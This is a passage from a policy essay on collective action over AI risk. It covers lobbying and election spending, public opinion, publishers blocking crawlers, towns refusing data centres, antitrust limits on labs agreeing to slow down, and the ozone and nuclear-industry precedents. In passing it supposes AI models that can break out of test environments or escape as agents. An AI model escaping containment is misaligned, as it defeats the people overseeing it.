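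Higher stakes do not solve this problem. If she values the law at $100,000 because it might save her life, her $50 still brings her an expected benefit of only one cent.

Olson thought large groups could organise if they had selective incentives, rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A trade union, for example, can make membership a condition of a job. A campaign for safer AI has few such incentives, because it cannot withhold a safer world from people who didn't join.

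Olson's claim about group size has exceptions. The sociologist Pamela Oliver argues that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, which she thinks explains findings that contradict his theory. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, show that the effect of size depends on how quickly effort becomes harder to spare as a person contributes more. If the tenth hour is at least ten times as hard to spare as the first, larger groups are more likely to win, even when their members have to divide the prize.

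Esteban and Ray expect wealthy groups, which can contribute money, to be small, and poorer groups, which contribute time, to be large. The public should therefore do better in elections, where each person has only one vote, than in lobbying, where a lab can easily spend more.

### Money on both sides

Lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in Washington in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. They represented 774 organisations, according to an OpenSecrets analysis in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Many were defence contractors, insurers and health-care companies with concerns of their own, so the total does not measure opposition to safety rules.

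AI companies spend little on lobbying by their own standards. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reported that Nvidia disclosed $2.15 million for July to September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record quarter for each. To match OpenAI's spending that quarter, a citizens' group would need about 15,000 people to give $100 each, and each would be tempted to let the others pay.

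Campaign money also came from a small group. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million from AI developers and a few executives and investors before the November midterm elections. But the donors disagreed about regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules, while Public First wants stricter ones. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's political committee had raised. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

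| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among its candidates | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary in New York | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Public First has spent money in support of AI regulation, although Infobae quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safety, as saying that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Olson's theory allows for such spending, because a single member with a large enough stake may pay for something that benefits the whole group. But the public's side then depends heavily on one lab, which may favour rules that suit its own business.

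The money had mixed results. Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost even though his supporters outspent his opponents. Leading the Future's record looks better than it was because many of its candidates held safe seats. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks mostly withdrew from direct support in the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. The Intercept attributed the withdrawal to the public's dislike of data centres and AI. The networks had organised easily, as Olson expects of small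 groups, but then found that their support could embarrass a candidate.

### What people want and what they vote on

How much voters seem to care about AI depends on what they are asked. In September 2026, Gallup asked Americans to name the country's biggest problem for its *Most Important Problem* series. One per cent named advancing technology, while 26 per cent named the government and 17 per cent the cost of living.

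People give AI more weight when a pollster mentions it. In a national exit poll of almost 80,000 voters, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Townhall's *President Trump's 2024 Coalition Just Crumbled. The Exit Poll Numbers Are Stunning* (2026). But 90 per cent said the same of government corruption, 89 per cent of the cost of living, 74 per cent of the war with Iran and 73 per cent of immigration enforcement. A politician who disappoints voters on AI may still keep their votes by pleasing them on other issues.

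The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people dislike for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which 65 per cent of adults opposed a data centre in their community. Asked why, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent the cost of utilities. Only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. A law that kept data centres quiet and stopped them from raising their neighbours' utility bills would satisfy many of these people without making AI less dangerous.

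Those who do worry about AI itself disagree about the remedy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that people wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A president can satisfy both wishes if China slows down too. Otherwise he has to choose between them, and can cite the polls in support of either choice. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 28 per cent of voters wanted the industry to oversee itself, 26 per cent preferred state governments and 24 per cent Congress. About four in ten people in the Los Angeles Times' poll trusted neither party on AI.

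Many people also benefit from the AI they worry about. An October poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* found that 57 per cent thought AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent thought it was good for them personally. A third saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction. Someone who gives up a useful chatbot loses its help and barely affects the labs' income, so it is consistent to fear AI and keep using it.

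### Blocking the crawlers

People who cannot change how labs behave can still protect what they own. Publishers have tried to stop crawlers, programs that copy web pages, from collecting their articles for AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a large collection of web text that developers use for training, and found that within a year websites had fully restricted at least 28 per cent of its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

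Blocking crawlers can reduce the load on a publisher's servers and help it sell access to its articles. The New York Times, for example, has licensed its articles to Amazon. However, the most common method is to post a file on the website asking crawlers to stay away, which they can ignore. In August 2025, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around such requests, which Perplexity disputed.

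Blocking AI crawlers can also hurt the publisher. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman compared news publishers that blocked them with publishers that did not. They estimated that blocking reduced large publishers' total traffic by 23 per cent and their human traffic by 14 per cent. If a chatbot can't access one newspaper's report, it may send readers to a rival's.

When a publisher blocks a lab's crawler, the crawler moves on to websites with less protection. A small blog has no lawyers to enforce a refusal and too few articles to interest a buyer. Labs also have the text they collected earlier, and they can train models on code and mathematics without newspapers. Blocking can therefore protect a publisher's income, if it works at all, but it doesn't protect the publisher from a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

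### Closing the door to machine-written reports

Volunteers maintain much of the software that the internet runs on, and AI has made it easy to send them long, plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its reward scheme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 genuine flaws, but he wrote in January 2026 that the share of genuine reports had fallen from above 15 per cent to below 5 per cent in 2025. He ended the payments to give people less reason to send rubbish. The drawing-tool company tldraw went further that month and began automatically closing code contributions from outsiders.

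In April 2026, Stenberg reported that curl was getting much less rubbish, although good reports were now arriving so fast that they took up hours of his day. Ending payments for reports seems to have helped, but AI models had also become better at finding real flaws, which may explain part of the improvement. People who wanted easy money could still send their reports to projects that paid.

A software project takes a bigger risk by refusing all outside reports of flaws than by ending rewards for them. When OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a compression tool, the developers could fix it for everyone because they received the warning. If they had stopped reading such reports, they would have saved time but left the flaw for an attacker to find. Stenberg avoided most of this danger by keeping a way to report flaws when he dropped the reward. Neither refusing reports nor ending rewards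 makes AI models less able to attack software.

### Refusing the data centre

Towns have more power than publishers, because a company cannot build without permission. Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed American data centre projects worth $98 billion between late March and June 2025. Talking Points Memo counted 41 ballot measures to limit data centres in November 2026, including a 180-day moratorium in Maine and a ban on construction in Ohio. Voters approved 40 of them. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted for restrictions.

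A town that refuses a data centre can protect its residents from noise and save their water, but their electricity bills can still rise if the centre is built elsewhere on the same grid. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against a large data centre called Project Blue. The developer carried on in the surrounding county with a design that needs much less water. The city had saved its water, but the centre would still draw power from the company that supplies the city.

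A company that wants to build a data centre needs only one willing town. If 20 suitable towns each have an independent 90 per cent chance of refusing, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will accept. A statewide ban is harder to avoid, if officials enforce it. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas said his state would stop issuing permits for data centres, but the campaign group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, according to *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin. The state then shut down its automatic permit system.

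Enough refusals could make computing power scarce and slow the labs down, so only this one of the three measures might eventually affect the most capable models. But scarcity would not make any lab more careful. Companies could move their projects abroad unless the government stopped them, and they could use their limited computing power for their most advanced models instead of for ordinary customers. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, limiting resources can even increase the danger when there are few firms.

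### Acting on the labs together

Publishers, maintainers and towns protect themselves by keeping AI away from something they control, but reducing the danger for everyone requires changing what labs are allowed to do or their incentives.

**Petitions** are the easiest way to take part. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked labs in an open letter to pause training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, and no major lab paused. In October 2025, the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for building it and a scientific consensus that it would be safe. More than 100,000 people signed. Free riding is a small problem for petitions because signing takes a minute. For the same reason, politicians can learn little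 from a long list of names about how many signatories would change their vote.

**Lawsuits** can overcome the free-rider problem when lawyers take their fee from the winnings, because no single victim has to pay for the case. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had copied from pirate websites, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. The case made pirated books expensive to use, but a lab can still train the same model on books it buys.

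Other lawsuits have been followed by changes to the products. In August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the next month. Character.AI, which faced similar suits, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. These changes protect families who never went to court. But courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm and can show who caused it, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe. The prospect of paying for the damage might still make a lab more careful beforehand, if the lab expected to survive the accident.

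**Collective bargaining** has worked well for some workers. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Its new contract stopped studios from requiring writers to use AI and from using machine-written drafts to reduce writers' pay and credit. The guild could punish members who worked during the strike, which is the kind of selective incentive Olson described. However, the contract binds studios, not the labs that build the models.

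Website owners are trying something similar with their data. The RSL Collective, which formed in September 2025, aims to license the text of many publishers together, much as songwriters' societies license music. A lab can do without one newspaper's text more easily than without the text of thousands. Such a group could ask for safety commitments as well as money, but its members would have to give up income to get them, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

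The labs' employees are better placed to act than most of the public. There are few of them, so they can act together without having to persuade millions of people, and their employers would struggle to replace them. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman abandoned a planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's staff objected to the group's campaign against Bores. He had already given the same amount earlier in the year.

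### What public pressure has achieved

The best counter-example to Olson is the US Senate's 99 to 1 vote on 1 July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban, and AI companies had lobbied Congress for one, according to Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting. The companies were a small group with much at stake, and they lost. If the ban had become law, the AI laws that New York and California adopted later that year might have had no effect. But besides public opinion, the ban faced opposition from governors and state attorneys general of both parties, who are also a small group with their own powers to defend.

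Voters have also removed officials from office. In November 2025, Georgians replaced two members of the commission that regulates their electricity company, after household bills had risen six times in two years and plans for data centres had divided communities, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025). A year later, Abbott lost his office to Gina Hinojosa, who had said his pause on permits was a pause in name only and promised a moratorium on data centres. Both results put pressure on the industry, but over electricity bills and data centres rather than the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

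The midterms may matter more for that risk. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, are about to enter the House with the new Democratic majority. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, said that members of Congress would be much more afraid of angering voters over AI than of the industry's spending, according to a syndicated report in NDTV Profit. He may be right, but little of the majority can be attributed to AI. In the survey in Talking Points Memo, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. But this is only a correlation, and voters in the exit polls cared more about corruption and prices.

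In July 2025, the public's side only had to block a proposal, which is much easier than passing one. A federal safety law would need the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance at each stage, its overall chance would be 34 per cent. Opponents who halved its chance in the Senate alone would cut that to 17 per cent. Leading the Future's spokesman made the same point after the election, saying that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

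## Would an agreement among labs to slow down be an illegal cartel?

The firms in Olson's example all wanted a higher price, but each left it to the others to produce less, which benefited their customers. American antitrust law is designed to keep rival firms in this kind of collective-action problem, because sellers who solve it usually do so at their buyers' expense. AI labs that agreed to slow down might make everyone safer, but they would also be agreeing to produce less, as the members of a cartel do.

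Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. The Supreme Court has long read this to cover only unreasonable restraints. Courts mainly use two tests (Felstead 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Under the per se rule, they condemn an agreement because of its type, without asking what harm it did or why the firms made it. Under the rule of reason, they weigh its benefits for competition against its harms. Courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason, but they normally apply the per se rule to agreements that fix prices, divide markets or restrict output.

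A pact to slow down can look like a limit on output because customers pay for a product that keeps improving. If four labs agreed to release a new model every twelve months instead of every six, their subscribers would pay the same price for slower progress. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that labs that promise to slow down together are in a much weaker legal position than labs that fund safety research together but set their own timetables. The firm thinks even a compelling safety argument would probably fail if a court decided that the sole purpose of a pact was to restrict production.

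The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was harmful. The safety concern was reasonable, since a badly designed bridge can kill people who had no say in choosing the engineer. Labs that agreed to slow down for safety would have to persuade a court that their case was different, perhaps because they were holding back only models that had failed a specific test.

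Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a lab can lawfully decide on its own to pause. Courts have also held that rivals are not conspiring if they merely watch and respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back because it expects the other to race if it doesn't. Real labs could probably do the same lawfully if they never discussed it, but then they could not reassure each other.

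### From shared findings to a shared speed limit

Felstead thinks most cooperation on safety is probably lawful. The table ranks four kinds of cooperation by legal risk. He does not rate joint release criteria separately, but they fall between a common test and an agreement to pause.

| What the labs do | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings and reports of incidents | Low | Including prices, release dates or product plans |
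| Write common tests and standards | Low | Designing the standard to keep rivals out |
| Adopt joint criteria for releasing a model | Uncertain | Promising one another not to release a model that fails |
| Agree to limit work on capabilities | High | Having no joint safety project that the limit serves |

An agreement between labs can violate antitrust law even if its purpose is good. Two labs that agreed on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research would be fixing prices. They would be dividing the market if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers to avoid duplicating work.

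In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones they had already released. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may have been the reason. Testing only released models can miss a lab that is racing in secret, because it would do so with unreleased ones. But a lab that tests a rival's unreleased model also learns what the rival will soon be selling. An outside evaluator who reported only whether the model had passed would reveal much less.

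Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses. A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the other labs stop work on similar models. They resume when someone has investigated the danger and the labs have adequate precautions in place. Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of the scheme's four versions:

- If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little risk.
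- If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court could well find it illegal per se.
- If each lab signs separately with the same auditor and promises to stop when any lab's model fails, one lab's failure still limits another's output. But the auditor's independence and objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, labs that obey it do not violate antitrust law.

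The argument for the third version draws on a 1984 case about college football. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams cannot play a game without agreeing on some rules, though it still ruled against the colleges' association. Labs would struggle to rely on this comparison, since each can sell a chatbot without the others' help.

A promise in OpenAI's charter could raise the same problem. If a careful rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to accept the assistance. A court might therefore treat the arrangement as an agreement to restrict output. OpenAI has not defined when the promise applies, so a court may never have to decide.

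### What the research exemption covers

Congress has already reduced the legal risk of some joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which began as a 1984 law, requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture or standards body under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual harm, rather than the usual triple damages. If they win, they may recover their legal fees.

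Suppose 50 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal pact made their subscriptions worth 5 per cent less for a year. Each subscriber would have lost $12, for a total of $600 million, and the labs would owe three times that total, or $1.8 billion. A 10 per cent chance of losing the case would therefore cost the labs $180 million on average. If the Act covered their cooperation, they would owe only the $600 million, and the average cost would fall to $60 million.

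The Act covers experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information, so it would probably protect labs that designed a safety test together. It does not cover agreements that restrict how a partner markets or provides its products, and Felstead thinks this excludes coordinated pauses. The exclusion exposes the labs to the per se rule and triple damages, though it does not itself make a pause illegal. The Act also guarantees the rule of reason only to people making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding may not qualify.

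Felstead suggests amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to specific dangers, with a time limit and a transparent process that others can review. Another possible model is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. The draft covers the exchange of information and assistance, so it would probably not protect a promise to slow down.

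The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed some collaborations lawful if the partners had no more than 20 per cent of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts competed with theirs. Those presumptions would probably not have helped the leading labs, but the agencies could write new guidelines for AI safety.

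### The exemption request and *Buist v. Anthropic*

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, he wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors, so the administration was accusing the labs of using safety to keep others out.

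On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow improvements to their competing products and so made subscriptions less valuable. They are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the conduct (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

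The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. A few days after the essay, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back further, to a July statement in which leading labs admitted "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The plaintiffs are therefore using the labs' public description of their collective-action problem as part of the case against them.

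The plaintiffs accept that AI should slow down for safety's sake, but they object to the companies privately agreeing to slow it down. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

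The plaintiffs may have trouble showing that the labs agreed to anything definite. A chief executive who says the industry should slow down has not necessarily promised to slow his own company, and OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents. The subscribers would also have to show that they would have had better models without the slowdown. Lehane's statement is more awkward for the labs, although companies can work together on safety without agreeing on how fast to develop models.

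The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. This part of the argument could do harm if it succeeds, because companies would learn not to ask whether something is legal, even when they are only trying to obey the law.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and take its dispute to private arbitration. The subscribers opposed this in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had refused to allow the separation (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

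The labs also face a lawsuit for not slowing down. On 12 November, non-profit groups asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI at the same four companies and Meta (Atkins 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). If the court granted the request, all five could stop without agreeing among themselves, and obeying a court order should not count as a conspiracy.

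### Is the existing law good enough?

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether labs that slow down for safety need special protection. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contains their written answers, without names. Most of the experts opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful.

Some experts thought the rule of reason could already separate genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. One admitted that fear of lawsuits might deter useful cooperation, but saw little reason to add many special exceptions to the law, and suggested that a standards body could deal with the safety problems under existing law. Several wanted the Department of Justice to tell companies that ask in advance how it would respond to a plan. They were cautious partly because industries have often used safety as an excuse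 for standards that shut out competitors.

One expert disagreed that courts and agencies could weigh safety against competition. The expert argued that the engineers' case might forbid it, that the agencies lack the expertise, and that allowing one outside benefit would invite arguments for many others. The expert still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

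That objection is hard to answer because the rule of reason was designed to assess effects on competition. A lab could argue that a safer chatbot is a better product, and a court could count that as a benefit to customers, but customers already pay for that kind of safety. The benefit of preventing an engineered pandemic goes mostly to people outside the market, and a court might refuse to count it. So existing law works best for the safety problems that competition was already likely to solve.

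Guidance shows how the agencies intend to act, but it also leaves labs open to private lawsuits such as *Buist*. It would probably give companies enough confidence to share test results, but a cautious company lawyer would want a statute or a government order before approving an explicit pact to slow down.

The exception is more explicit in European law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements between companies that restrict competition, including agreements that limit technical development. But it allows an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Labs could argue that a pause met these conditions, although they might struggle to show that slower development was a form of progress. The EU also has a special exemption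 for joint research. The reasoning, which Felstead quotes, is that partners with complementary skills are likely to advance technology. That fits a joint safety laboratory better than a joint decision to do less research. Victims of a European cartel cannot claim triple damages, but the European Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. An American waiver would not protect a lab from such a fine.

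### Who profits from a slowdown?

The critics argue that labs could profit from a slowdown even if AI were harmless. Suppose two labs each earn 10 a year from subscribers and spend 4 on their next models, mainly to avoid losing customers to each other. If they agree to halve that spending, each makes a profit of 8 instead of 6. Their willingness to sign is therefore not evidence that the danger is real. Customers wait longer for better models and have no better alternative to switch to.

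A slowdown is more profitable for a pact's members if nobody else can catch up, so they also have a reason to hinder newcomers. Suppose a pact requires $50 million of safety tests before each release. A lab with annual revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on one round, while a start-up with $200 million would spend a quarter. This is the "moat" in the administration's complaint. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, share the suspicion and call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse", but they think safety talks could go ahead with the right structure.

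Whether a limit protects the leading labs depends on what it restricts. If labs agreed not to exceed a certain level of capability, the most advanced would have to wait there while smaller ones caught up. The leaders would lose much of their advantage, which is the opposite of what a cartel wants. They would keep it if the pact instead gave each lab a share of computing power based on how much it already had. The kind of limit labs propose can therefore be evidence of their motives.

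The reply to the critics is that competition on speed harms people outside the market. Felstead quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI and warned that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others who can "cut corners to catch up". In several of the race models, more competitors increase this pressure. Antitrust law generally presumes that more output is good, which is reasonable for bread but less so for goods whose production poisons a river. A cartel of polluting factories might overcharge its customers but also leave the river cleaner by producing less.

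Suppose a slowdown costs customers $10 billion by delaying better models, and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 2 percentage points. The expected benefit is $20 billion, so the slowdown is worthwhile even if the labs make extra money from it. A court that considered only the market for AI would count the $10 billion loss but not the $20 billion benefit. If the slowdown lowered the chance of disaster by less than 1 percentage point, the critics would be right on cost alone. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much a slowdown would lower that chance.

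The reply is a better argument for slowing down than for letting the labs decide how much. Companies that set a common pace would choose the one that suited them. Gan's best rule for the labs left out both customers and victims, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms sometimes earn the most by taking turns at risky development. So even if a slowdown is a good idea, the subscribers' lawyers have a good point about who should make the decision.

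### Safeguards against a cartel

Government supervision most directly addresses the concern that the labs would be setting their own output. An official body could decide which dangers justify a pause and when work may resume. It could also attend the labs' meetings and stop any discussion of prices or customers. Antitrust officials know little about escaped AI agents, so a body with technical expertise would have to judge the danger. The labs would still influence that body, because they know the most about their own models.

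Open membership would make it harder to use a pact against newcomers. Any lab could join on the same terms, and the cost of testing could depend on a company's size. Chinese critics have raised the same problem about countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the state newspaper China Daily compared the pact to a club that writes its rules before saying who is invited. A pact open to every lab would conflict with Amodei's aim of keeping democratic countries ahead of China. A pact open to every company in America and allied countries, but not to Chinese labs, would answer only the American critics.

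Time limits would stop a pause from becoming a permanent way to save money. For example, labs could pause training for 90 days on models that can break out of a test environment, and extend the pause only if an independent evaluator still found the containment inadequate. However, a short limit would suit a specific fault better than a general lack of safety knowledge, which could take years to remedy. Labs might also use the pause to prepare a burst of releases for the day it ended.

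Even with all three safeguards, a private agreement would need legal protection, and the federal government is unlikely to give it soon. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and his administration has dismissed the labs' request. A state might be able to provide protection, because federal antitrust law generally tolerates private restraints that a state has clearly authorised and actively supervises. But the state would need enough staff to supervise some of the largest companies in the world, and the administration is already challenging state AI laws. For now, the labs can safely share what they learn about a danger, but each has to decide on its own whether to slow down in response.

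## What has made rivals cooperate on shared risks in other fields?

Rivals in other fields have sometimes cooperated against a shared danger. In 1987, governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and nearly all of them later gave them up. American nuclear power companies accepted inspections by their own industry after an accident at one plant threatened them all. American chemical companies also adopted a common safety code, but nobody enforced it, and the companies that signed up cut their pollution no faster than those that did not.

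### The ozone treaty

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy ozone, in refrigerators, foam and aerosol sprays. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted in 1997 that CFCs do the same damage wherever they escape. A country that gave them up alone would have paid the whole cost and received only part of the benefit.

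The Montreal Protocol reduced what a country could gain by staying out. Its members may not trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries that have not joined.

Suppose giving up CFCs leaves a country 4 units worse off, after counting the benefit to itself. Without a trade ban, the country loses those 4 units if it joins the treaty, whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that the trade affected by the ban is worth 8 units to the country and is spread evenly across the world. Under the ban, the country keeps this trade only with countries that made the same choice about joining.

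| Share of other countries that have joined | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 8 |
| Half | 0 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 2 | 2 |
| All | 4 | 0 |

The ban turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which joining is better once more than three-quarters of the others have joined. Gorecki (2019) calls the real treaty a coordination agreement for this reason.

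Payments made it easier to reach that point. Since 1990, rich members have covered poorer members' extra costs of complying. By 2009 they had contributed more than $2.5 billion, according to Scott Barrett's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (Policy Exchange, 2009). In the example, a payment of 3 would lower the share needed from 75 to 56 per cent. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reported that India had planned to make and use more CFCs, but joined in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help pay for the change.

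The payments also made the trade ban fairer. They left poor countries no worse off than without a treaty, so members could reasonably penalise any that refused to join.

Threats to ban trade often fail because they hurt the countries that make them. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this treaty's threat was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If they had cut production while still trading with outsiders, factories outside the treaty would have taken their business and undone much of the environmental benefit. Members never had to impose the ban.

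Cooperation was also easier because other chemicals could do the same jobs as CFCs. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, so they gained a new market as they lost the old one. A panel that included industry experts advised governments on which uses had alternatives. Once companies knew that a new substitute would lead governments to phase out the chemical it replaced, they had a reason to invent one. Governments adjusted or amended the treaty seven times in its first 11 years.

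The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had a much weaker penalty. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But it could avoid the extra cut by insisting on a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part, or by exceeding its limit again. Canada's emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its Kyoto limit, and its government had given up trying to meet it.

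Barrett acknowledges that ozone was an unusually easy problem. Every country stood to lose, the replacements were fairly cheap, and the benefits were large, so it is hard to know how much the trade ban achieved by itself, though India's decision suggests that it mattered. Compliance has also been imperfect. Smugglers built a black market in CFCs, and Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman cite research that detected a rise in China's emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals.

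### Hostages of each other

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had run their plants well. In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the companies responded.

Suppose 50 companies run equally risky plants, and an accident at any one of them would ruin the industry's reputation. A company that made its own plant completely safe would remove only 2 per cent of the danger to its business. If all 50 accepted inspections that halved the risk at each plant, every company would face half the danger. Each company therefore stands to gain far more from having the other 49 inspected than it would lose by being inspected itself.

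The heads of the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) says they did so on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter. But Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the transformation of commercial nuclear power* says the companies incorporated the institute before that panel issued its final report, and that they believed they could deal with regulators and problems at their plants better together.

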